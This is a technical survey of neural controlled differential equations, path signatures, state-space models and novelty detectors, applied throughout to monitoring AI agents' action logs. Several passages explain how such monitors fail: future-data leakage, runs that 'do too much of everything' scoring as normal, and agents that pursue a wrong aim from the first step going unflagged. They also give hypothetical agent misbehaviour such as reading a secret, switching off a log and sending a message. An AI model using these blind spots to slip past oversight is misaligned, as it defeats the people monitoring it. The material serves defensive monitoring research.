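Suppose an agent has sent 0, 0 and 1 messages by minutes 0, 1 and 2. The natural cubic spline through these points dips to about −0.09 at half a minute. If the agent had instead sent no messages by minute 2, the curve would stay at zero. A neural CDE with a time channel can compute the area under the curve, which over the first minute is −0.0625 in the first case and 0 in the second. Its state at minute 1 can therefore reveal a message that the agent has not yet sent. A developer who tests such a model on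 stored runs could mistake this leak for an ability to predict harmful actions. That apparent ability would vanish once the model was monitoring live agents.

*Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks* (Morrill, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares four ways of joining the points. The last column of the table shows how many thousand times the solver evaluated f in one pass through a set of Beijing air-quality records.

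| Method | When the state is free of later data | Evaluations (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural cubic spline | Only once the series is complete | 4.6 |
| Straight lines | At each observation, if no values are missing | 5.4 |
| Hermite spline with backward differences | At each observation, if no values are missing | 4.8 |
| Rectilinear path | At every moment | 16.3 |

The Hermite spline joins each pair of neighbouring points with a separate curve and sets the slope at each point from the change since the previous point. This removes the corners that slow down a solver when straight lines join the points. The rectilinear path is a staircase that holds every value at its last observation while time advances, then holds time still while the values move to the new observation. It has twice as many pieces and many corners, which is why it needs more computation. Prediction errors on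 the Beijing data were similar for all four methods.

A monitor that gives a score after each step could use straight lines or the Hermite spline if every channel had a value at every step, but this is rare in agent logs. For example, the number of failing tests is known only when the agent runs the tests. If it runs them at steps 5 and 7, a straight line between the two results makes the value at step 6 depend on step 7. The rectilinear path avoids this. It also lets the score change while nothing is happening, which is useful when an agent has been stuck on one command for forty minutes.

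A monitor meant to stop an unauthorised payment must give its score after the agent proposes the payment and before the surrounding program carries it out, so the log has to record the proposal and the response as separate observations. Earlier processing must also not leak later data into earlier observations, as dividing a channel by its maximum over the whole run would.

According to Kidger, the solver's steps can be spaced either by clock time or by the number of observations, because the exact solution of a neural CDE does not depend on how fast the path is traversed. If a session sits idle for two days, a solver with fixed steps in clock time would take nearly all of its steps during the wait. Spacing the steps by observations avoids this, and the time channel still records how long the wait lasted.

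### Taking longer steps through long runs

Neural CDEs become slow and less accurate on very long series, because the solver has to follow every small movement of the path. The log-ODE method takes larger steps. It divides the path into windows and replaces the path in each window with its log-signature. With two channels and a truncation level of 2, the state in each window follows the ordinary differential equation

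dz/du = f₁(z) ΔX₁ + f₂(z) ΔX₂ + [f₁, f₂](z) × area,

where u runs from 0 to 1 over the window, ΔX₁ and ΔX₂ are the changes in the two channels, and the area is the signed area from the previous section. The Lie bracket [f₁, f₂] is the derivative of f₂ times f₁, minus the derivative of f₁ times f₂. It measures how much the result depends on which channel moves first.

In the worked example, f₁ = 1 and f₂ = z, so the bracket is 1 × 1 − 0 × z = 1. Suppose one window covers both actions. At truncation level 1, which leaves out the area, the final state is 1.72 for both orders. At level 2 it is 2.58 for read-then-send and 0.86 for send-then-read, much closer to the exact values of 2.72 and 1.

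Morrill, Salvi and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Rough Differential Equations for Long Time Series*, built a model on this method. They train a network to output one column for every term of the log-signature instead of computing the brackets. The model typically ran about ten times faster than a plain neural CDE, on series of up to 17,000 observations. But the network has to output more columns. At level 2, it needs 21 columns for six channels, 2,145 for 65 channels, and about 13 million for 5,121 channels. The researchers saw little benefit on short series, so the method would help little with a ten-step action log. It would suit a path with one point for every token of a long task.

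Windows also delay a live monitor's scores. If each window covers 32 steps and the score changes only when a window closes, a harmful action at step 3 doesn't affect the score until step 32. The monitor can avoid this delay by recomputing the log-signature of the unfinished window after every step, which takes extra computation.

In *Log Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Walker, McLeod and colleagues (2024) compute the brackets from f itself. Their model, the Log-NCDE, therefore needs only one column per channel, as in the original neural CDE, and is still a universal approximator. Each evaluation at level 2 takes about 3v times as much computation for v channels, or 18 times as much for six channels. In their tests, the longer steps saved more time than the extra computation added. The Log-NCDE took an average of 2,128 seconds to train over six datasets, compared with 6,650 for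 the plain neural CDE and 7,284 for the neural rough differential equation.

The brackets require f to have well-behaved derivatives, so Walker, McLeod and colleagues use a smooth activation function and can add a penalty on large weights. They stop at level 2, partly because higher levels need much more computation and partly because nobody had proved the necessary bounds on a network's derivatives. All these models have to process a run in order, since the solver must compute each state before it can evaluate f there.

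### Linear equations and state-space models

Linear CDEs remove that restriction. If the path moves in a straight line between two observations, its effect on the state is multiplication by a single matrix. A computer can group these matrices in any way without changing their product, so it can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand steps. This speeds up training and the scoring of stored runs but does little for a live monitor, which receives one step at a time.

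Linearity need not reduce what the model can express. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that linear CDEs with dense matrices, in which every entry may be nonzero, can approximate any continuous function on a compact set of paths, provided that the driving path includes time. If the state is large, the matrices can even be random, and training need only adjust the output weights. The drawback of dense matrices is their size. With a state of 64 numbers, the model needs a matrix of 4,096 entries for each channel.

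State-space models, a family of recurrent networks with linear updates, use diagonal matrices to reduce this computation. Muca Cirone and colleagues show that two of these models, S4 and Mamba, are linear CDEs in continuous time. In S4, the path that multiplies the state consists only of time, so the model weights each past input only by its age. In Mamba, that path depends on the input, so the model can keep or discard inputs according to their content.

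A linear CDE loses information about the order of events when its matrices are diagonal. In its formula, the terms S(1, 2) and S(2, 1) then always have the same coefficient, because A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. By the shuffle identity, their sum is S(1) × S(2), which is the same for read-then-send and send-then-read. A separate input term in these models recovers some information about order, but the weight it gives to an earlier input can depend only on a comparison between two points of the path, not on everything that happened between them. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that stacking enough diagonal layers, each driven by the output of the one below, restores the full expressive power.

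They tested this on a task in which a model must combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. A monitor would face a similar problem if it had to know which of five files held the customer data while an agent kept swapping their names. With one layer, a recurrent network and a dense linear CDE each exceeded 90 per cent accuracy at every sequence length up to 20. S4, Mamba and a transformer needed more layers as the sequences grew, and none reached that accuracy at length 20 with four layers. Other researchers have reached that accuracy at this length with four layers by tailoring each model's design.

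In *Structured Linear CDEs*, Walker, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for matrices that require less computation than dense ones but are more expressive than diagonal ones. The table compares the main options for a state of 64 numbers.

| Form of the matrix | Trainable entries per channel | Universal as the state grows | Keeps its form when multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 4,096 | Yes | Yes |
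| Diagonal | 64 | No | Yes |
| Dense blocks of 8 along the diagonal | 512 | Yes, if the largest block also grows | Yes |
| Diagonal plus a matrix of rank 2 | 320 | Yes, if the rank also grows | No |
| Sparse, with one entry in eight | 512 | Yes | No |
| Diagonal times a fixed matrix of +1s and −1s | 64 | Yes | No |

The last column matters because matrices that lose their form when multiplied take as much computation to multiply as dense ones, which removes much of the benefit of parallel computation. Block-diagonal matrices keep their form. On six datasets, a block-diagonal model matched the average accuracy of the Log-NCDE and took 55 seconds per thousand training steps instead of 1,131, but used about 50 per cent more memory. The theorems describe what happens as the state grows without limit, and Walker, Yang and colleagues leave open how much a model of fixed size can express.

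### Sampling gaps and errors on new data

A model can fit its training runs and still do badly on new ones. *On the Generalization and Approximation Capacities of Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Bleistein and Guilloux, 2023) gives an upper limit on the gap between the error on training runs and the error on new ones, which holds with any chosen probability below 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. It rises with the size of the state, the depth of f and the number of channels.

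The limit also contains the factor (1 + cg)ᴷ, where K is the number of gaps between observations, g is the longest gap as a fraction of the total duration, and c depends on the size of the weights and the maximum speed of the path. The refund run has nine gaps, and the longest is 95 of its 371 seconds. If c = 1, the factor is 7.8, compared with 2.6 for ten evenly spaced observations. A second result gives a limit on the error from sampling a continuous path, and this limit is proportional to the longest gap.

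Bleistein and Guilloux trained 300 neural CDEs to distinguish rough random paths from smoother ones, using five randomly chosen observation times for each model. The difference between training error and error on new data tended to increase with the longest gap between observations, as the theory suggests.

These results apply only loosely to agents. They assume that all series share the same observation times and that the underlying path never moves faster than some fixed speed, but each agent run has its own timing and its action counts jump. If an action log records every action, the counts between two entries are known exactly, so a long gap is a problem only for things that change unrecorded, such as the file system while a long script runs. The theory also assumes that new series come from the same source as the training series, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that has started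 to behave in a new way.

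## What benchmarks on irregular time series show

Neural CDEs handle gaps in their data well. When introduced in 2020, they were also more accurate than comparable recurrent networks, but newer state-space models now do better on long, complete recordings. Almost all of these tests are supervised, meaning the model trains on many labelled examples of every class, so the results are better evidence about handling gaps than about detecting rare misbehaviour.

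### Recordings with points removed at random

Kidger and colleagues, who introduced the neural CDE, compared it with four models related to the gated recurrent unit (GRU). GRU-Δt takes the time since the last observation as an extra input, and GRU-D adds a learned decay between observations. ODE-RNN uses a neural ODE to evolve its hidden state between observations. GRU-ODE is a continuous version of the GRU that responds to the path's current value instead of its changes. All five models had a similar number of weights. The researchers tuned the settings for ODE-RNN and reused them for the others, which if anything put the neural CDE at a disadvantage.

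The first test used 2,858 recordings of a pen writing a single letter. Each recording has 182 points, which give the pen's position and the force on its tip. The researchers deleted 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the points at random, and the models had to identify the letter from 20 possibilities. The table shows the percentage of letters each model identified correctly, averaged over five runs, and the memory it used.

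| Model | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | Memory (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural CDE | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 1.3 |
| ODE-RNN | 95.4 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 14.8 |
| GRU-D | 94.2 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 17.0 |
| GRU-Δt | 93.6 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 15.8 |
| GRU-ODE | 92.6 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 1.5 |

The neural CDE made less than a third as many errors as ODE-RNN and used less than a tenth of the memory. Both models' accuracy stayed level as more points went missing.

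This kind of gap is also fairly harmless because a pen moves smoothly, so the 55 or so points left after the heaviest deletion still trace the letter. If an agent's log lost 70 per cent of its entries, one of the missing entries might record the only payment the agent made, and no curve through the remaining entries would recover it.

Kidger and colleagues also tried a task with no gaps, where they expected the older models to do better. They used 34,975 one-second recordings of ten spoken words, each converted into 161 evenly spaced points with 20 channels. The neural CDE classified 89.8 per cent of the recordings correctly and ODE-RNN 65.9 per cent. However, much of that difference came from runs in which training failed. ODE-RNN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across runs, and the best runs of ODE-RNN, GRU-D and GRU-Δt matched the neural CDE. The neural CDE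 again used less memory (0.17 GB against 1.40 GB for ODE-RNN), but neural CDEs took roughly five times as long to compute as ordinary recurrent networks.

These results depend a lot on the set-up. When Morrill, Yang and colleagues repeated the pen task without deleting any data, they got 99.3 per cent accuracy with a Hermite spline but only 83.6 per cent with the natural cubic spline, which had given more than 98 per cent in the original experiments.

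### When the timing is itself informative

Gaps in real records are seldom random, because doctors take more readings when a patient worries them.

Kidger and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a model knows which measurements hospital staff took and when. They used the intensive-care records of 40,335 patients from a 2019 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical data. The records cover 34 measurements that change over time, such as breathing rate, at hourly resolution, but only 10.3 per cent of the values are present. Each model used the first 72 hours of a patient's record to predict whether the patient would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at any time during the stay. The researchers ran each model with and without the information about what was measured and when, which the neural CDE received as a running count for each measurement.

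| Model | AUROC with observation record | AUROC without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural CDE | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| GRU-Δt | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.874 | 0.833 |
| GRU-D | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| GRU-ODE | 0.852 | 0.771 |

The neural CDE came first with the counts, though its lead over GRU-Δt was smaller than the variation between runs. It dropped to fourth without the counts. Kidger and colleagues point out that this second comparison is slightly unfair, because GRU-Δt, ODE-RNN and GRU-D still received the time since the last observation.

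Morrill, Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MIMIC-IV, a database of 76,540 intensive-care admissions, using the rectilinear path so the model could run in real time. They predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care, how long the stay would last and whether sepsis would develop. Length of stay is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model | Death (AUROC) | Length of stay (error) | Sepsis (AUROC) |
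| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural CDE with counts | 0.943 | 0.099 | 0.795 |
| Neural CDE without counts | 0.908 | 0.110 | 0.770 |
| GRU-D | 0.930 | 0.148 | 0.801 |
| GRU-Δt with observation record | 0.924 | 0.142 | 0.801 |
| GRU without any timing | 0.846 | 0.236 | 0.791 |

The counts helped the neural CDE on all three tasks. Timing information helps more on some tasks than on others. It raised the GRU's score for predicting death by almost 0.08 but its score for sepsis by only 0.01.

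Making predictions live did not reduce accuracy much, if at all. The rectilinear path scored 0.906 for predicting death, while the natural cubic spline, which lets later observations affect earlier parts of the path, scored 0.859. However, the rectilinear path required the solver to evaluate the network nearly seven times as often.

In agent monitoring, it matters whose behaviour the timing reflects. A model that counts blood tests partly detects doctors' suspicions. Similarly, if human reviewers take extra snapshots of an agent's files whenever a run worries them, a detector trained on those logs could score well by counting snapshots, but it would then miss the runs that no reviewer had suspected. How often the agent runs the tests or reopens a file is a safer clue, because it reflects the agent's own behaviour.

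Of these tasks, the sepsis task comes closest to detecting a rare event, because only about 5 per cent of the 40,335 patients developed sepsis. That is still about 2,000 patients, and the models could learn from most of them. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' collection has only 184 failed agent runs.

### Long recordings and the current leaders

Morrill, Salvi and colleagues tested a plain neural CDE and their own neural rough differential equation on EigenWorms, a dataset that tracks the movements of roundworms over 17,984 time points. The task is to classify each worm as normal or as one of four mutant types. The neural CDE took 22 hours to train and classified 62.4 per cent of worms correctly. The neural rough differential equation, which summarises short windows by their log-signatures, classified 83.8 per cent correctly after 2.4 hours of training, using windows of four points and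 a truncation level of 2.

Shortening the series explains only a small part of this gain. Giving the neural CDE only every fourth point raised its accuracy to 66.7 per cent. Keeping more of the signature, up to level 3, didn't help, and gave 76.9 per cent with the same windows.

By contrast, level 3 was best for estimating vital signs from pulse and heart traces of 4,000 points, and it cut the error for heart rate from 9.82 to 2.97. For breathing rate, however, an ODE-RNN that read 128 points at a time had an error of 1.62, close to the 1.51 of the neural rough differential equation with windows of the same length. Taking longer steps therefore mattered much more for that task than using the log-signature.

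Walker, McLeod and colleagues then assembled what has become a common test for long series. They took the six datasets with the longest series among those with more than 200 recordings in the UEA archive, a public collection of classification tasks. Their Log-NCDE, which computes the log-signature's effects from the network itself, had an average accuracy of 64.3 per cent. The state-space models S6, S5 and Mamba averaged 62.0, 61.8 and 58.6 per cent, and the plain neural CDE averaged 60.2 per cent. Only the plain neural CDE took longer to train than the Log-NCDE, which took 2,128 seconds on average, compared with 245 for S5 and 1,554 for Mamba. The Log-NCDE also did best at estimating heart rate from even longer series, each with 49,920 readings from a wrist-worn sensor.

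The number of channels affects the methods' run times very differently. MotorImagery, one of the six datasets, consists of brain recordings with 64 channels. *Scalable Memristive-Friendly Reservoir Computing for Time Series Classification* (2026) reports that the neural rough differential equation took 14,166 seconds on it, the plain neural CDE 4,685 and the Log-NCDE 1,153. On EigenWorms, which has few channels, the neural rough differential equation was about three times as fast as the plain neural CDE. Paths made from activations would be closer to MotorImagery in number of channels, even after PCA reduces them to 64 components.

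Linear CDEs solved most of the speed problem, and those with block-diagonal matrices did so without losing accuracy. Walker, Yang and colleagues found that models with diagonal or dense matrices scored two to three points lower on average than block-diagonal ones across the six datasets. They suggest that the diagonal model was not expressive enough and that the dense one, with its many weights, overfitted.

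State-space models have since achieved higher accuracy. *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* (2026) lists results in which D-LinOSS, a state-space model built from damped oscillators, beats the Log-NCDE on five of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Log-NCDE (%) | D-LinOSS (%) | Mamba (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EigenWorms | 85.6 | 93.9 | 70.9 |
| EthanolConcentration | 34.4 | 29.9 | 27.9 |
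| Heartbeat | 75.2 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| MotorImagery | 53.7 | 61.1 | 47.7 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 83.1 | 88.9 | 80.7 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 53.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Average | 64.3 | 68.0 | 58.6 |

These averages are less informative than they look. Guessing would get about half the answers right on MotorImagery and SelfRegulationSCP2, which have two classes each, and about a quarter on EthanolConcentration, which has four. Always choosing the most common class would get about 72 per cent right on Heartbeat. All three models are clearly better than a guess only on EigenWorms and SelfRegulationSCP1. The test sets are also small. If a dataset has 200 recordings and researchers keep 15 per cent for testing, a single recording changes the score on that split by more than 3 points. A lead of a point or two in the average could easily come from the choice of splits, though D-LinOSS's eight-point lead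 on EigenWorms is harder to explain that way.

Transformers and convolutional networks do poorly on the longest series. *LogSig-SSM* (2026) reports that a standard transformer ran out of memory on EigenWorms. In a separate comparison, *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) found that ConvTran, a transformer with convolutional layers, misclassified 35 per cent of the worms, a convolutional network called HInception 59 per cent, and the simplified state-space model MS4N 14 per cent. The order was reversed on several of the archive's other datasets. On Epilepsy, for instance, ConvTran's error rate was 2.6 per cent and MS4N's was 6.1 per cent. The best model for a ten-step action log might therefore differ from the best model for a path with one point per token.

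Researchers still use signatures, now by building them into other models. *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* describes a state-space model whose state holds signature terms, with recent movements weighted more heavily. On all six datasets, a truncation level of 2 or 3 did better than level 1 on the validation data. The higher level improved test accuracy on five of them, including by eight points on EigenWorms, so information about the order of changes was evidently useful there.

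The LogSig-SSM model computes log-signatures over windows once, before training, and passes them to a state-space model. On EigenWorms, it ran a thousand training steps in 4 seconds using 362 MB of memory, while Mamba took 122 seconds and used 13,486 MB. The strongest practical argument for using signatures on long recordings may now be that they compress the data well.

### Long recordings with most of the data missing

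The six datasets are regular. *TIDES* (2026) notes that all the series within each dataset have the same length and no missing values. Walker, Bloch and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Embeddings of Irregular and Asynchronous Data for Online Log-NCDEs*, made them irregular by removing 30, 70 or 95 per cent of the inputs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. LRU, the linear recurrent unit, is a close relative of the state-space models.

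| Model | Nothing removed | 30% removed | 70% removed | 95% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-NCDE | 64.3 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 60.9 |
| Block-diagonal linear CDE | 64.0 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Plain neural CDE | 60.2 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| LRU | 61.7 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| Mamba | 58.6 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| S5 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 56.7 |

At every level, one of the CDE models has the highest average. Their lead is narrow, and the comparison leaves out D-LinOSS, so it shows only that path methods perform at least as well as the older state-space models on incomplete data, not that they are the best methods for it.

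More strikingly, the deletions barely reduced any model's accuracy. LRU lost less than a percentage point when 95 per cent of the data was removed. On datasets where the models are close to guessing, they have little accuracy to lose. EigenWorms still has about 900 time points after such a cut, and neighbouring points in a recording of a crawling worm are nearly identical, whereas the entries in an action log are much less redundant.

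Walker, Bloch and colleagues also tested ways to represent the surviving data. Their method records each observation as a change from the previous one and adds one to a count for that channel, without filling in values between observations. They changed only the block-diagonal model's input, then ranked the model against the seven others at each level of deletion. Its average rank was 3.03 with their method, 3.39 with Hermite splines and about 4.1 when they filled the gaps with estimated or average values. The advantage over splines is small, but changes and counts suit an agent's log, where a value interpolated between two entries, such as half a payment, would make little sense.

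In the same study, one training step on EigenWorms took 26 seconds with a plain neural CDE and 0.009 seconds with the block-diagonal model using log-signatures. That cuts the time for ten thousand steps from three days to a minute and a half. The block-diagonal model was also more accurate, at 86.1 per cent compared with 75.0 per cent.

### Signatures as plain features

A conventional classifier can also take signatures as input directly, with no differential equation to solve. The best-known success of this approach is in the 2019 PhysioNet competition, the source of the sepsis records above. Morrill and colleagues won it with *The Signature-Based Model for Early Detection of Sepsis* (2019), which gave signature terms and hand-designed clinical features to an ensemble of decision trees. The model scored 0.360 on a scale where never raising an alarm scores 0 and the best possible alarms score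 1. Because the model used both kinds of feature, we can't tell from this result how much the signatures contributed.

The competition's organisers, Reyna and colleagues, also tested the entries on patients from a hospital system whose records no competitor had seen. They concluded in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (2020) that generalising to different hospital systems remained a challenge. A monitor for AI agents could face a similar problem when a company swaps the model inside its agent or gives the agent new tools, because either changes the source of the data.

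Morrill, Fermanian and colleagues, whose study of 26 datasets suggested adding time and a basepoint to the path, also reported that a signature classifier with sensible default settings was competitive with the methods of 2020. Signatures have done less well in independent rankings. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) compared the main families of time-series classifiers on 112 standard datasets and 30 new ones. HIVE-COTE 2.0 and MultiROCKET-Hydra did significantly better than the rest. HIVE-COTE 2.0 is a large ensemble, while MultiROCKET-Hydra passes each series through thousands of untrained convolutions and fits a linear classifier to the results. Among the methods based on summary features, FreshPRINCE, which computes hundreds of ordinary statistics, ranked first, ahead of signatures.

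That comparison used series with a single channel, which is close to the worst case for signatures. There is no order between channels to record, and the only cross terms come from time or a delayed copy of the series. For a monitor that tracks one quantity, such as tokens per step, ordinary statistics or random convolutions are probably better. The result is weaker evidence about paths that combine reads, messages and payments.

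### Order of events and unfamiliar conditions

Artificial tasks can isolate the ability signatures are supposed to provide. Walker, McLeod and colleagues generated 100,000 random six-channel series and labelled each by whether a particular signature term was positive. The term involved one, two, three or four channels. Neural CDEs did best overall, as expected when the label is the solution of a CDE. LRU, S5, S6 and Mamba did well with one or two channels and got worse with three, and only Mamba among them did well with four.

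A rule such as "the agent read a secret, then switched off the log, then sent a message" also depends on the order of events in three channels. But the researchers acknowledge that the other models, though weak on this task, did not perform poorly on the real datasets. Whether this weakness would matter for monitoring agents depends on how often misbehaviour shows up only in such combinations.

Another such ability is tracking a changing state over a long run. Walker, Yang and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. One task, parity, is to determine whether a certain symbol has appeared an odd or even number of times, and guessing gets half the answers right. A monitor would need the same ability to work out whether an audit log is on after an agent has toggled it repeatedly.

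| Model | Parity (%) | Average of four tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 100 |
| Linear CDE, diagonal with one dense block | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| Linear CDE, blocks of 4 | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| Mamba | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Transformer | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The linear CDEs had the best averages among the models that can process a whole sequence in parallel, but the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, was nearly perfect. Parallel processing does little to help a live monitor, so any path method for agents ought to beat an LSTM baseline.

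Tolerance of irregular timing also depends on the training data. Walker, Bloch and colleagues generated pairs of related waves and sampled them in four ways, from regular readings of both waves to a sparse pattern in which one had far fewer readings than the other. A model trained only on the regular readings performed poorly on the sparse pattern, perhaps because it had learned shortcuts that worked only for regular data. A model trained on the sparse pattern remained accurate on all four. An agent monitor trained on runs from a fast test server, with every channel filled in, could fail in the same way when tools respond slowly and some results never arrive. Including sparse, uneven logs in its training data would be a simple precaution.

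## Detectors trained only on normal paths

Detectors trained only on normal paths have identified unusual handwriting, ship tracks and radio signals with good accuracy. Turning their scores into alarms is harder, because a threshold that suits one sample of normal runs may give too many false alarms with another. Some abnormal behaviour is also so close to normal that a detector is bound to miss most of it.

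### Three scores for a new path

All these detectors need a corpus, a collection of runs that someone has accepted as normal. The simplest score is the distance between a new run's signature and the average signature of the corpus. Gasteratos, Jacquier and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty detection on path space*, write it as

f(x) = ‖S_N(x) − E[S_N(X)]‖,

where S_N is the signature truncated at level N, X is a random normal run, E is the average over such runs and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance.

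This score can fail badly when normal runs fall into distinct groups, as in the earlier example of an equal mixture of read-then-send and send-then-read runs. At level 2, each of those runs scores √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71. A run in which the read and send counts rise together matches the average exactly and scores 0, so it looks more normal than any run in the corpus, although it resembles none of them.

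Cochrane, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly detection on streamed data*, score a run by its distance to the nearest normal run, which they call its conformance. They measure this distance with the variance norm, which accounts for how the features vary together. If v is the difference between two runs' lists of features and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features across the normal runs, the squared norm is vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

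For example, let the two features be the number of files read and the number of edits made, and let the corpus contain four runs, at (2, 2), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (8, 8). Each feature has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. For a difference of a reads and b edits, the squared variance norm is then

(5a² − 8ab + 5b²)/9.

| New run | Nearest normal run | Difference | Ordinary distance | Variance norm |
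| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (11, 11) | (8, 8) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| (8, 2) | (6, 4) | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The run at (11, 11) is further away in ordinary distance, but the run at (8, 2) is more anomalous under the variance norm. Reads plus edits vary a lot among the normal runs, with a standard deviation of 4.24, so the first run's excess of 6 is only 1.41 standard deviations. Reads minus edits have a standard deviation of just 1.41, so the second run's gap of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations. In general, the variance norm is the largest such number of standard deviations over all weighted sums of the features.

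Changing a channel's units, for example from seconds to minutes, leaves the scores unchanged. *Novelty Detection on Radio Astronomy Data using Signatures* (Arrubarrena, Lemercier and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a fixed path to the start of every run doesn't change them either. So if every agent run opens with the same set-up commands, the scores are the same whether or not the analyst includes those commands.

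Scoring a run by its variance-norm distance from the corpus average would not work well with many features. With 400 independent features, each with a variance of 1, a typical normal run is about 20 units from the average. A run exactly at the average would be extremely unusual, but it would get the lowest possible anomaly score, 0.

Comparing a new example with the nearest normal one has better theoretical support. If normal data follow a Gaussian distribution and a set contains at least half of the probability, a new normal point has at most a 0.14 per cent chance of being 3 or more units from that set, however many features there are. But a finite corpus is only a sample from such a set, and Cochrane and colleagues acknowledge that when there are too many features for the sample size, essentially every new example looks anomalous.

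They also prove that any path outside the corpus has an infinite variance norm at a high enough truncation level, because some weighted sum of signature terms is the same for every run in the corpus but different for the new one. With five channels and a truncation level of 4, the signature has 780 terms after the initial 1. A corpus of 100 normal runs can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so almost any new run will differ from them in some other direction.

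The one-class support vector machine (SVM) uses the signature kernel k, which measures the similarity of two runs. It gives each normal run xᵢ a weight αᵢ, scores a new run by

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

and flags the run if the score is below a boundary ρ. The weights add up to 1, and training chooses them to make Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) as small as possible, which concentrates them on runs at the edge of the normal set. For n training runs, no weight may exceed 1/(γn), where the analyst chooses γ. Training runs beyond the boundary all have the maximum weight, so they can make up at most a share γ of the corpus.

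The three scores differ on new runs when the corpus contains equal numbers of read-then-send and send-then-read runs. In the table, the distance to the average and the conformance score use level 2 of the signature, and the SVM uses all levels.

| Run | Distance to average | Conformance | SVM score (flag if below 4.38) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read, then send | 0.71 | 0 | 4.38 |
| Both counts rise together | 0 | 1 | 4.25 |
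| Read twice, then send twice | 4.36 | Infinite | 12.79 |

Only conformance marks both new runs as unusual. The SVM misses the run with two reads and two sends because kernel values grow with the size of the signature, so an agent that does too much of everything scores as very normal. Dividing each kernel value by the sizes of the two signatures corrects this, but the run in which both counts rise together then scores 0.90, above the boundary of 0.84, and passes as normal.

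### Handwriting, ship tracks and single-channel series

Cochrane and colleagues tested conformance on 10,992 digits that 44 people wrote on a tablet. They treated each digit from 0 to 9 in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The corpus contained about 750 normal examples on average.

| Truncation level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature terms | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
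| AUROC | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Level 1 records only the displacement from the pen's starting point to its end point, so an AUROC of 0.901 means much of this task doesn't depend on the route the pen took. Most of the remaining gain came at level 2, which adds the signed area. The task is easier than most monitoring problems, because a 3 differs from a 7 along much of its length, while a harmful agent run may differ from a normal one in a single step.

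The next test used ship positions that the US Coast Guard collected in January 2017. Tracks of ships longer than 100 metres counted as normal, and those of ships of 50 metres or less counted as anomalies. The researchers cut the tracks into pieces whose ends were 4, 8, 16 or 32 kilometres apart and used signatures of level 3. As a baseline, they gave the mean and covariance of the points in each piece to an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector. The table shows AUROC for the 32-kilometre pieces.

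| Changes made to the path | Conformance | Mean and covariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.740 | 0.733 |
| Time differences | 0.848 | 0.803 |
| Time differences and lead-lag | 0.877 | 0.817 |
| Time differences, lead-lag and invisibility-reset | 0.891 | 0.815 |

Conformance did better in 30 of the 32 combinations of path changes and track lengths, and its best result was 0.891, against 0.823 for the baseline. Without any changes to the path, the two were almost equal at this track length. Timing mattered a lot, probably because large and small ships move at different speeds. The two methods used different features and different detectors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from signatures and how much from the variance norm.

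For single-channel data, Cochrane and colleagues added a time channel, truncated the signatures at level 5 and compared conformance with a detector based on shapelets, which are short stretches of a series that are typical of the normal class. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal cases passed. Conformance scored higher on 19 of 28 datasets, lower on seven and the same on two. However, they chose the best threshold for conformance after seeing the test labels, so a deployed detector would probably do worse. Some datasets are also tiny. Beef, for example, had ten training series and only two normal series for testing.

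In the same experiment, raising the share of anomalies in the training corpus from 0.1 to 5 per cent reduced balanced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.81 on one dataset (Wafer) and from 0.97 to 0.86 on another (CBF). Conformance is especially vulnerable to this, since a single anomaly in the corpus makes every similar case look normal.

### Faint radio interference

Arrubarrena and colleagues used conformance to find human-made interference in radio telescope data. Their system, SigNova, computes level-5 signatures with 62 terms and compares them with a corpus of clean recordings. According to *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022), it can detect much fainter interference than the two main existing tools, SSINS and AOFlagger.

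SSINS and AOFlagger estimate normal behaviour from the recording they are checking rather than from a clean corpus, so interference that lasts throughout the recording becomes part of the estimate. In a simulation, both tools missed constant interference 30 times as strong as the thermal noise, while SigNova detected it. A monitor that compares an agent's latest steps only with its earlier ones has the same weakness, because an agent that pursues the wrong aim from the first step shows no change to detect.

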